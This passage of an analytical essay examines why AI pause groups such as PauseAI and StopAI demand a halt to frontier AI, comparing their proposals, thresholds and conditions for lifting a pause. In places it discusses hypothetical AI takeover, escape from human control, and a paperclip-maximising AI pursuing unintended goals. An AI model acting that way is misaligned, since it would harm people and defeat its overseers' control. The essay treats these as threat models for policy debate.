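# Why AI pause activists want a halt: unsolved alignment and unapplied precautions

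## The groups, their demands and the two gaps

AI pause activism is a campaign by a handful of grassroots groups to halt development of the most capable artificial intelligence. It began in the spring of 2023. The best-known groups are PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands, and StopAI (also spelled Stop AI), which started in San Francisco and takes a harder line. Their members protest outside the offices of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. StopAI members have also blocked office doors, and police have arrested several for it.

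The activists mainly fear that AI smarter than people will escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. They demand a halt because they believe that nobody knows how to make such AI safe and that the companies building it will not apply even the precautions they know of.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them across nearly all of it. The groups do not all define these terms the same way. In its proposal to governments, Stop AI uses AGI only for a system more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human in every domain, and expects such a system to quickly become a superintelligence.

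Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In an article on the San Francisco protesters, Morgan (2026) retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known thought experiment about a misaligned AI. Someone tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it does, at the cost of human lives. The AI pursues a goal its owner did not intend, even though nothing in it has broken down.

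### The two gaps

The knowledge gap is the claim that nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, and the adoption gap is the claim that developers will not apply known precautions. Both terms are analytical labels, not the activists' own words.

Suppose a company tests a model for months and never sees it do anything harmful. If no experiment or calculation can show how a later model will behave once it is cleverer than the testers, the company faces the knowledge gap, however careful it is. An open letter about Google DeepMind illustrates the adoption gap. PauseAI's British branch published the letter in August 2025, and more than 60 UK politicians signed it. According to the branch's *One year of PauseAI UK*, they complained that the company had failed to uphold its AI safety commitments. This is an adoption gap because a company can keep such commitments without a scientific breakthrough.

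Advanced AI is safe only if somebody knows a method that makes it safe and everyone who builds it uses that method. If nobody knows such a method, a law requiring companies to use it would achieve nothing, and inspectors would have nothing to check. The only sure way to avoid a dangerous system would then be not to build it. But this justifies a halt only if the danger is grave enough to outweigh the technology's benefits and people would actually comply.

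Suppose a method for aligning AI exists, but companies skip it to save time or money. Enforcement might then be enough. Governments can require a precaution, inspect companies and fine offenders while development continues, as they do with aircraft and medicines. A halt could still be a sensible stopgap until inspectors are in place, but the companies' failure to use the method would not by itself show that a halt is needed. A halt is also a precaution that someone has to adopt, so activists who expect no restraint from companies have to seek it from governments or through a pact among the companies.

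The knowledge gap comes in a weak form, "not yet", and a strong form, "never". The weak form supports a conditional pause, meaning a halt to training more powerful models that ends when a stated condition is met (the lifting condition). The strong form supports a permanent ban, which no condition would lift. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, recorded in September 2025, StopAI co-founder Guido Reichstadter said his group's founding principle is that superintelligence is "inherently too dangerous of a technology ever to be built". He contrasted this with PauseAI's position, which opposes building it until someone can do so safely. The adoption gap becomes pressing again when a conditional pause ends, but it hardly affects the case for a permanent ban, since on the strong view no precaution short of not building would be worth adopting.

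The adoption gap takes three forms, and they point to different remedies.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, stressed broken promises at a protest outside OpenAI in February 2024. OpenAI had just deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and reports that it had taken on the Pentagon as a client followed within days. Elmore also recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, and that in November it turned out it could not. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* reports that she asked what the point of such policies was if they did not restrict the company. Her answer was outside regulation, which would bind the company where its own policies do not.

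Competition is a separate problem because it can keep companies from pausing even when they all act in good faith. Each company might prefer that all of them stop rather than none, but still lose by stopping alone. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers took this view in an interview for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023). He thought the companies had no interest in destroying the world, but that a pause was unlikely, partly because none of them trusts the others to join it. The natural remedy is a coordinated pause, which each company accepts on condition that its rivals credibly halt too.

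The harshest charge is recklessness: that developers see the danger and continue because they care too little or want the rewards too much. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of StopAI's leadership council, told Morgan that corporations run the world "and they don't care what happens to people". If she is right, a pact among companies would need inspections and penalties to hold, because a reckless company would cheat.

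Some activists focus almost entirely on the failure to apply precautions. One is Sheremet, who joined a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. He had left a master's course in AI before finishing his thesis because, he told Dazed, "I realised that the main problem is not technical".

### The letter of March 2023

The movement began with an open letter of 22 March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

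The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) describes both gaps in one sentence. It says laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The race is the adoption gap, and the lack of understanding and control is the knowledge gap in its weak form. To address both, it proposed that laboratories and independent experts use a six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

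The Future of Life Institute asked for less than its critics often supposed. It explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that research in general could continue, as could systems already on the market. The pause could apply only above some threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most researchers considered this a fair proxy for how powerful the model would be. The institute cited a precedent from genetic engineering, where scientists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA until the Asilomar conference of 1975 had drawn up rules. It also granted that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months. Yet the letter set six months as the minimum length of the pause without tying its end to the letter's separate standard for building powerful AI at all, which was confidence that its effects will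 be positive and its risks manageable. PauseAI later dropped the six-month period and kept the idea of a standard.

The signatures are weaker evidence for either gap than their number suggests. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 people, nearly all of them early signatories, received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of an actual pause when they signed, and most did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. They did agree that AI development was moving too fast. The study is unreviewed coursework with a small, self-selected sample, so it cannot establish what the other signatories believed, but it is evidence against treating each signature as an endorsement of the text.

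No general pause followed. The companies, as Morgan puts it, continued "full speed ahead".

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and took the name from the letter. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and the Future of Life Institute has since become its largest single funder. PauseAI now has a network of local chapters in several countries. It demands a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", as quoted in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. PauseAI's supporters dislike the label "anti-AI", and the group says many of them are technological optimists who reluctantly came to accept the extinction risk.

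PauseAI US is separate from the international group, though their similar names cause some confusion. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, founded it and runs it from Berkeley. Da Rui and Fournes, writing for the international group, call it a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach, but the two groups' demands are close. In February 2024 Elmore told VentureBeat that she wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe".

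### StopAI and the break with PauseAI

StopAI, founded in 2024, wants governments to ban AGI and superintelligence permanently. Most accounts name Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter as its founders, but the Consistently Candid podcast episode *Should we be engaging in civil disobedience to protest AGI development?* adds Remmelt Ellen, and a Stop AI (2025) press release lists Derek Allen as a co-founder.

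Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI. They wanted to break the law in protest, which PauseAI forbids. Volunteers for PauseAI US sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law, organisers turn away signs with images of blood, and one volunteer at each protest keeps the pavement clear. In November 2025 PauseAI US stated that StopAI exists because PauseAI US's leaders had not let the two men carry out illegal actions "such as chaining themselves to the doors of OpenAI". The full statement circulated with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Morgan, who interviewed Reichstadter on a hike, similarly reports that the two men bonded over civil resistance and direct action and that the new group grew out of this.

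In October 2024 StopAI announced a sit-in at OpenAI's gate, a tactic PauseAI would not allow. An organiser wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that members would return after every arrest until a court held them in custody to await trial. The organiser said they would plead necessity at trial, the defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm.

The two groups' aims differed even before they split over tactics. On 12 February 2024 PauseAI US and Kirchner, who was then campaigning under the name No AGI, held a joint protest at OpenAI. Elmore wanted a pause until AGI was safe, while Kirchner told VentureBeat that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place". His reasons that day had little to do with alignment. He feared that people would lose the meaning they find in work, and he preferred research on emulating the human brain, which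 would keep human thought "at the forefront of intelligence". The groups protested together despite this open disagreement over a pause or a ban, and parted later over law-breaking. Both sides' accounts explain that split, but could mislead readers into thinking that StopAI and PauseAI differed only in their methods.

Neither founder is still in StopAI. Morgan says Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while the group has since written that it removed him. StopAI expelled Kirchner that November after, according to the group, he assaulted a fellow member and renounced nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

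### Newer groups

Stop the AI Race, which appeared in early 2026, marched through San Francisco that March from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's, joined by members of StopAI. It demands that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. The novelist Robin Sloan marched because of that demand and, in *Stop AI march*, praises it as an objective that somebody could conceivably meet. It is the plainest form of a coordinated pause, and it makes most sense if the obstacle is the race between laboratories. A laboratory head could accept it without any view on whether alignment is solvable.

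Roger Hallam, a founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, announced the launch of the British group Pull the Plug in February 2026. Its one-line demand is to "give ordinary people a say in how AI is used in our lives". This rests on neither gap, because people might want a say over a technology even if it were perfectly safe. On 28 February the group marched through London with PauseAI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes PauseAI's leaders speaking about existential risk and other speakers about other harms. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who came because of the extinction risk, found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood generally hostile to big technology companies, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

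The table gives each group's leading premise. Several of them use more than one.

| Group | Main premise | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (2023) | Knowledge gap, weak form | A temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems |
| PauseAI US (separately run) | Knowledge gap, weak form, with broken promises | A global, indefinite pause on frontier development until AGI is safe |
| StopAI (2024) | Knowledge gap, strong form | A permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence |
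| Stop the AI Race (2026) | Adoption gap: a race nobody can leave alone | A public commitment from each laboratory head to pause if all the others credibly do |
| Pull the Plug (2026) | Neither gap: the public has no say | A say for ordinary people in the use of AI |

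## PauseAI's case for a pause until AI can be built safely

PauseAI has written a proposal asking governments for a pause, with a definition of the models it would halt and a plan for enforcement. The group explains its reasoning and answers objections on other pages of its website.

### What PauseAI would stop

In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause would cover any model that had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

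A model can exceed the compute limit while staying under the size limit. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 10^11 parameters, a tenth of the size limit, would cross the compute limit after training on about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 is roughly 10^25. The capability test is for still smaller models that better training methods might make dangerous. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI admits that this test is hard to enforce because a model's capabilities are hard to predict before training.

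PauseAI's proposed pause would leave nearly all narrow AI systems legal, including image recognition for diagnosing cancer, because they are small. PauseAI would ban very large narrow systems, arguing that a narrow model may have to learn a great deal about the world to do its one job well. For instance, a powerful enough video generator might be able to produce a film of an AI planning a successful takeover.

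In a revision of its proposal dated 4 February, PauseAI (2025) removed GPT-4 from the text and asked for a temporary pause on the most powerful general systems. The capability test became an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 scored about 86% when OpenAI released it, so the threshold stayed at about GPT-4's level. The limits on size and compute stayed the same. The revised text was still online on 19 April 2026, when the website AI for Less Suffering recorded passages from it.

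In 2023, a training limit set at GPT-4's level would have frozen the frontier where it was, because no one had released a stronger model. Companies have since trained and sold many stronger models, so the same limit would now push training back below what already exists. In either case, the limit would apply to training and would not require companies to delete finished models. A company might keep running a model it could no longer legally build, but its next one would have to be weaker unless the company could guarantee safety. PauseAI's *FAQ* says that almost all existing AI would be legal under the proposal. That is probably still true by number of systems, but the leading chatbots now run on models above the limit.

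PauseAI drew its line at GPT-4 to leave a safety margin. It did not consider the models of the time, or most of their immediate successors, an existential threat, but it expected that some model would eventually become one if companies kept building, and nobody knows which. Many models above the line have since been trained without incident. This is consistent with PauseAI's forecast, but it makes the margin harder to defend, because governments would now have to ban the making of products that millions of people use for fear of some later product. A line at today's frontier would be easier to win support for, but it would give up a margin whose size nobody can measure.

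### A treaty, an agency and approved training runs

PauseAI wants individual countries to start pausing at once, above all the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are. But it does not expect any country or company to give up its competitive advantage for long while others carry on, so its main aim is an international treaty. In 2024 it wanted every member of the United Nations to sign one. By February 2025 three international AI safety summits had produced nothing legally binding, and PauseAI asked for a new treaty-making process that would be faster than the usual one and that no single country could veto. It called the participation of both the United States and China crucial. Its French branch made the same point by calling a march for 14 November 2026 from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, as Boero (2026) reports in *Une marche pour arrêter la course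 l’IA va traverser Paris*.

Even without vetoes, a country could refuse to join the treaty or cheat. PauseAI supports punishing countries that break the treaty. It thinks economic sanctions may be enough but accepts that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases, even though it forbids its own members to break the law in protest.

An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would run the system. It would hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research, test models for dangerous capabilities before approving their release, and approve new training runs above a certain size. PauseAI gives a billion parameters as an example of that size, a thousandth of the limit in the pause itself. Developers could train models between the two sizes with the agency's permission, while anything over one of the pause's three limits would need a guarantee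 of safety. Even GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. If a treaty adopted PauseAI's example, the agency would have to license nearly everyone who trains a language model, far more developers than the few frontier companies the group usually talks about.

Inspectors would look for secret training by tracking the specialised chips (GPUs) it needs, monitoring electricity use, visiting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks this is feasible because few firms make the chips. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used in training, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The industry would stop if any of the three did, so PauseAI also lobbies for a halt in the supply chain, which could bring about a pause without a treaty. In December 2025 the group protested in Amsterdam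 to urge ASML and the Dutch government to stop supplying companies that develop superintelligence.

Counting chips works only while training requires many of them. PauseAI expects people will one day be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore wants governments to consider limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and restricting improvements in computer hardware.

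Another reason to restrict hardware is to prevent a hardware overhang, in which lifting a pause all at once could bring a sudden leap in capability because chips had kept improving. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, whom PauseAI quotes, points out that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continues through a pause, AI systems will be 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. PauseAI sees strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely, but it takes the concern seriously and would include relevant hardware improvements in the pause. The pause would therefore start with a few companies' largest projects and, the longer it lasted, extend to what computer scientists may publish and what chipmakers may improve.

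### Why development must stop and why governments must stop it

PauseAI uses the knowledge gap to argue for a pause, since alignment is unsolved, and the adoption gap to argue that governments must impose it, since companies are competing. Its FAQ makes both arguments when it explains why the group protests against companies that say they want regulation. PauseAI objects that OpenAI means to reach superintelligence first even though the company does not believe it has solved alignment. It adds that the companies are caught in a "race to the bottom", sacrificing safety for competitive advantage, and concludes that governments must step in.

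PauseAI's FAQ cites surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction, at 14% on average, with a median of 5%. AI safety researchers averaged 30%. PauseAI asks whether anyone would board an aircraft whose engineers gave it a 14% chance of crashing. A regulator would ground such an aircraft even at 5%, so the comparison is partly fair. But aircraft engineers can draw on tests and crash records, while these researchers were guessing about a machine that does not exist. PauseAI itself warns of selection bias, since people who fear AI tend to go into safety research and people who expect good things of it go into AI.

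Governments could restrain the companies, but governments are racing too, and PauseAI describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma. Like the companies, each government would lose by stopping alone. A treaty changes this by penalizing cheating. It deters a country if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, is larger than what the country expects to gain by continuing to race. This is why PauseAI focuses so much on inspections and sanctions.

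But a country gains by winning the race only if it can control what it builds. A government that fully accepted the knowledge gap would see little point in being the first to create a superintelligence. PauseAI leaders Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, the group's chief executive, similarly argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that if everyone believed what the heads of the frontier companies believe, "AI research would be shut down tomorrow". If they are right, part of the race would end once enough people understood the danger. Some of it would remain, because the systems that come before superintelligence bring money and military power, and each country may hope to stop just in time.

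PauseAI does not divide its case this neatly, and some of its texts fit the division better than others. The *Theory of Change*, which fits well, lists race dynamics first among the reasons there is no pause yet, and says that people inside the companies tend to understand the risks but have strong incentives to work on capabilities. The FAQ fits less well because it also presents the race as part of the danger, since a company that sacrifices safety to get ahead builds a worse system than it could have. The worst fit is the charter that PauseAI Global (2026), the international organisation, adopted in March. The charter describes the pause as time for legislation to catch up and for adequate safeguards. Its statement of purpose does not mention unsolved alignment, so a reader who knew only the charter could conclude that only good rules were missing.

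PauseAI also wants AI under democratic control, and would want this even if alignment were solved and precautions were applied. It considers a superintelligence, however safe, too powerful for any one company or country to control.

### What would end the pause

The clarity of a conditional pause depends on its condition, which PauseAI has worded in several ways. Versions appear in its proposal, its FAQ, the charter, the 2026 essay and a petition update, *Thanks for supporting our petition that AI-safety should be the focus* (Vinje, 2025).

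| Text | Condition on safety | Condition on governance |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal (PauseAI, PauseAI) | People know how to build the systems safely, and a system's safety "can be guaranteed" before training | Democratic control |
| FAQ (PauseAI) | People know how to build "provably safe" AI | Democratic control |
| Page on the risks of a pause (PauseAI) | A "broad consensus" that people know how to build frontier AI safely, or proof that they can | The consensus must cover the democratic side as well |
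| Petition update (Vinje) | People know how to build the systems safely | People can govern them for everyone's benefit |
| Charter (PauseAI Global) | Binding international safety standards are in place | The standards bind internationally |
| Essay (da Rui and Fournes) | People know how to keep superintelligence safe and under control | None stated separately |

These conditions could be met at very different times. If a treaty required every developer to pass demanding tests, but no one could prove that a model that passed was safe, the charter's condition would be met but the FAQ's would not. If someone found a proof of safety before governments had agreed on a treaty, the FAQ's condition on safety would be met but the charter's would not. Whether there is a "broad consensus" depends on whose agreement counts, which PauseAI does not specify.

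Taken literally, the strictest wordings, "guaranteed" and "provably safe", demand more than regulators require of aircraft, which are allowed to fly on evidence that failures are very rare. Critics object that researchers need to work with powerful models to learn how to make them safe. PauseAI replies that the agency could approve certain training runs, so that people could learn from bigger systems "if we can assure their safety". That is circular if the purpose of the run is to find out how to assure safety. The agency could avoid this problem by approving only runs slightly above the limit, on the grounds that models of that size are probably harmless, as the FAQ says of the next few generations. But that is a much lower standard than a guarantee. In case research stalls anyway, PauseAI also mentions using other technologies to augment human intelligence.

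Another objection comes from Nick Bostrom, who worries that fear of AI might one day make all AI development taboo, so that humanity would lose its benefits, including its help against other dangers. PauseAI answers that it can reduce this risk by stating clearly when development should resume. That answer is sensible, but it would be stronger if the group always stated the same condition.

PauseAI also concedes, in both versions of its proposal, that alignment "may be unsolvable", and says that in this case "we should never allow training of such systems". Its conditional pause can therefore become permanent without any change in policy. PauseAI Global says in its charter that it is not asking for AI development to stop permanently, but this is compatible with the proposal only as a statement of what the group hopes for. The group cannot promise governments or investors that the pause would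 end.

If alignment is impossible, PauseAI and StopAI would in practice want the same thing. They disagree about whether to assume now that it is impossible. PauseAI's *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments* presents the weak form of the knowledge gap, that people could learn to develop AI safely "if we had more time". The agency's regular meetings on safety research make sense on that view, but would be pointless if we already knew that AI could never be developed safely.

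### Unaware, trapped or reckless

The essay by da Rui and Fournes is more about why the pause has not happened than about the pause itself. They sort companies, states and citizens into three types, each with its own obstacle.

The first type, which includes most of the public and some companies and governments, is unaware of the catastrophic risk and needs to hear about it. The second type, which includes some company leaders and policymakers, believes that the race is inevitable and that dropping out would only make the outcome worse. Da Rui and Fournes agree that pausing unilaterally is not a long-term answer, and want to show this group a way to stop together. The third type is reckless and "prepared to gamble everyone's lives" to win. Persuasion will not work on this group, so a treaty has to bind it.

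This typology is more useful than a general complaint about companies because it shows why no single remedy is enough. It is hard to tell companies trapped by competition from reckless ones. A chief executive who says he would stop if his rivals did may be sincere or may be making excuses, and he behaves the same way in either case as long as they carry on. PauseAI can leave the question open, since a treaty with inspections would bind both kinds of company. Da Rui and Fournes also say that the companies either underestimate how hard alignment is or are reckless about it. The underestimate is a mistake about the knowledge gap, and more information might correct it.

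PauseAI's activists think the main obstacle is political. They give the hypothetical example of a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Acting would use up political capital and set her against an industry that her own government is trying to attract, and no voter has written to her about the issue. The example draws on PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group and asked for more public support. The activists conclude that politicians lack a body of voters who visibly care about the issue and will remember it at the next election.

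This is an adoption gap in government, because the politician knows of a precaution and thinks it justified but still does not take it, much like a company that skips a safety test. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI had called politicians' lack of information and emotional insight the core problem, although it already suspected that well-informed politicians might refuse for economic reasons to slow down. In 2026 the group shifted its emphasis to that refusal, and recruiting voters became more important than improving the argument.

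The evidence for the claim is thin. One politician's request for public support shows that she would find it useful, but it doesn't show that nothing can happen without it. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, came about without a strong constituency, but reply that the incentives to continue are far stronger this time. When a critic of the essay raised the "Fable ban", a one-off executive ban with no organised public behind it, Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say policymakers never act without a constituency. He defended the narrower claim that a lasting, internationally coordinated pause needs a counterweight because it goes against both a powerful industry and governments' wish for supremacy. He added that if one executive imposes a ban overnight, another can lift it just as quickly.

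Events in September 2026 cast some doubt on even the narrower claim. NDTV's *Pause AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty to pause AI and ban superintelligence, a day after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had agreed on the need to slow down. The immediate impetus came from the industry. Fournes dated the surge of interest from the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon and urged supporters to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians for the next few days. This fits his theory that a sudden event creates an opportunity that an organised movement uses to change policy. However, a senator's appeal is far from a treaty, and it is unclear how much PauseAI's organising contributed to that appeal.

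Da Rui and Fournes call the pause an instrument for preventing catastrophe, and they would back a better one if it emerged. They chose this demand partly because a movement "cannot rally behind a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". Fournes has added that a precise demand makes it harder for other political actors to capture the movement, and that a large constituency would help many other policies too, such as red lines or an international agency. These are good reasons for a campaign to have one slogan, but not evidence that a pause is the best policy. The group's argument for that still depends on the two gaps, and Fournes says he considers the pause the most sensible policy on its merits.

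### Holly Elmore and PauseAI US

PauseAI US (2024) relies on the same proposal, referring readers to it for concrete steps in a fundraising paper of September 2024. The American organisation argues for campaigning in the United States because most of the companies are there, and calls a pause "the only sensible response" to the risk from superintelligence. Da Rui and Fournes are less committed to a pause and would give it up for a more effective measure, though this difference may be partly because the two texts are almost two years apart.

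Holly Elmore's case rests more on distrust of the companies. Her 2024 complaint about OpenAI's discarded promises was typical. She also thinks that meaningful technical work on safety will come only after a halt, once a regulator has real power over the industry, and she regards working at an AI company as part of the problem. In her view, the companies' failure to adopt precautions helps keep alignment unsolved, because they employ many of the people who might solve it and draw them into defending the race. The international group, PauseAI, has been kinder to the companies, calling it lucky, "in a way", that people worried about AI risk founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that safety is part of their culture.

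The two organisations also disagree about whom to ally with. Elmore sees PauseAI as a coalition of anyone who thinks a pause would be good, and is comfortable with opposition to the AI industry itself. Da Rui and Fournes want to keep their distance from general anti-AI feeling, though they have marched with groups that care mainly about present harms. Their chapters must keep to a common message under a licence that the central organisation can revoke.

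Elmore and Fournes are closer on compromise. Elmore believes the campaign is worthwhile even if it wins only weaker safety measures, and Fournes says much the same of the constituency he is building. But PauseAI warns that a pause in one country, or a badly enforced international one, could be worse than no pause because it could let worse actors reach AGI first.

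## StopAI's case for a permanent ban

PauseAI would let a company build advanced AI once somebody can guarantee its safety, but StopAI thinks nobody ever will. StopAI gave its reasons in a 2025 proposal to governments, and one of its members has since defended them before a San Francisco jury.

### From missing proof to "never"

In the proposal, Stop AI argues in three steps:

1. No experiment can show that AGI will stay safe forever. (This is a claim about evidence.)
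2. Nobody should build AGI without proof that it will stay safe forever. (This is a moral rule about acceptable risk.)
3. Therefore nobody should ever build AGI.

The case for a permanent ban holds only if the required proof has to be experimental. If a mathematical proof would also do, someone might eventually supply one, and the ban would lose its justification. In February 2025, StopAI's co-founder Sam Kirchner avoided this problem by leaving out the word "experimentally" and saying there is "no way to prove that something smarter than us will stay safe forever" (quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*). That rules out every kind of proof, so it needs much more support than the claim about experiments. Some people close to the group have offered formal arguments that control is impossible, but the proposal does not use them.

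StopAI's claim that no experiment can show AGI will stay safe forever is almost certainly true, because testers can try only a finite number of situations. But the same limit applies to dams and vaccines, and people use those anyway. If StopAI is right, AGI differs from them in how much harm a failure would do.

StopAI points out that humans have wiped out many less intelligent species, and argues that AGI might likewise develop a goal that leads to our extinction. The comparison shows that living alongside something more intelligent can be dangerous even if it bears no malice. The comparison is weaker as a forecast of what AGI will do, because none of those species designed humans or could test them first.

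StopAI applies its moral rule even when the promised benefit of AGI is as great as a cure for cancer or a solution to climate change. The best defence of such a strict rule is that extinction is irreversible. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes, but nobody would survive human extinction to learn from it.

It also makes sense to care about "forever", because a small annual risk accumulates. If AGI had a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction each year, humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. But the total risk can stay small if the annual risk falls fast enough. If the annual risk began at one in a thousand and halved every year, the total would never exceed two in a thousand. Someone who cares about the distant future could therefore accept good evidence that the risk is falling rapidly, without insisting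 on certainty.

Deciding not to build AGI can't meet a demand for certainty either. No experiment can show that humanity will survive forever without AGI, which might have helped it stop a pandemic or deflect an asteroid. StopAI could reply that people have survived natural dangers for a very long time, so the yearly risk from them must be low, while nobody has experience of living with AGI. This is a fair reply, but it relies on comparing probabilities, and by that standard a small enough risk from AGI might be acceptable too.

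If the rule required a risk below one in a million instead of proof, StopAI could justify a permanent ban only by arguing that nobody will ever be able to show that the risk is that low. Nobody can show it today, but researchers' methods may improve, so the current lack of evidence would support only a pause until someone can, which is PauseAI's position. StopAI's ban is permanent mainly because the group demands certainty, and much less because of what people have learned about AI.

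PauseAI demands almost as much safety as StopAI in its strictest wordings, "guaranteed" and "provably safe". Under those wordings, the two groups roughly agree on how safe AGI would have to be but disagree on whether anyone could ever show that it is that safe.

StopAI has a separate argument for acting immediately. It cites predictions by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others that AGI could arrive within a few years, and admits that these may be wrong. StopAI says that if five years pass without AGI, "then that is fine", but if AGI is a year or two away, people have to stop it now because "there is no turning off a superintelligence". The group places the point of no return at when AI can invent better AI than the best human researcher can, since AI could then improve itself repeatedly. This is a good reason not to wait until forecasters agree, but it supports a pause as well as a ban. Stopping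 too early is also only "fine" if little is lost by stopping, and StopAI's demands would mean giving up a great deal.

### What StopAI wants governments to do

StopAI wants governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI models, destroy the existing ones and permanently ban new ones. The group considers a model general-purpose if it is at least as capable as GPT-4. Such a model can learn tasks nobody programmed into it, and StopAI fears these could eventually include AI research.

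This ban covers much more than AGI. It includes GPT-4, which StopAI does not claim met its definition of AGI. To justify banning such models, StopAI needs the further premise that they could soon improve themselves into something far more powerful. PauseAI also drew its line at GPT-4's level, but its pause would apply to training and leave finished models in use, whereas StopAI would have companies delete models that millions of people rely on.

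Governments would also disband any company devoted solely to general-purpose AI, and any division devoted to it in other companies. They would track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and cut off companies that tried to build a banned model. StopAI also makes demands about harms that AI already causes, including a total ban on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Its reasons for these demands, which include fraud, lost jobs and damage to democracy, would apply even if someone could prove AGI safe. The group says it does "not necessarily" want to ban all AI, "just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive."

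Stop AI proposes a new US federal agency to protect Americans from AI. Its members could not profit from AI and would have to understand it well enough not to need AI companies' explanations. Both requirements are sensible if companies cannot be trusted to report on themselves. But Stop AI considers it most important that members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve", meaning the problem of controlling how AGI or superintelligence behaves. The group warns that people without this belief would fail to take the steps needed for a permanent ban.

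This requirement rules out a condition for lifting the ban. A pause can end only if someone can judge that its condition has been met. If a researcher brought the agency a method for controlling AGI, members who still believed control was impossible would have to conclude that the method was flawed, and any member convinced by the evidence would no longer be qualified to serve. Congress could still repeal the ban, but not on the advice of the government's own experts.

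Choosing officials who think something is impossible is sometimes reasonable. A patent examiner can safely assume that nobody will invent a perpetual-motion machine, because the laws of thermodynamics are so well established. No comparable law shows that AGI is uncontrollable, and if StopAI is wrong about this, an agency run by officials who share its view would be slow to recognize the mistake.

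The required belief also goes further than the group's argument. People might be able to control AGI without proof that it will stay safe forever, just as a driver can control her car without being able to prove that she will never crash.

### A limit of an eightieth of a second

StopAI would begin by destroying and banning every neural network trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which it says is about what GPT-4 took. A neural network is the type of program behind nearly all modern AI. The group expects this limit to become obsolete as better algorithms let developers get the same results with less computing, so as a precaution it wants to lower the limit to 10^12 FLOP, ten trillion times less.

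It describes the lower limit as similar in power to IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 "with 80 teraFLOPs". But Watson's 80 teraFLOPS is a speed, 80 trillion operations per second, while the limit is a total number of operations. At Watson's speed, the two limits correspond to these running times:

- 10^12 operations: 10^12 ÷ (8 × 10^13 per second) = 0.0125 seconds, or an eightieth of a second.
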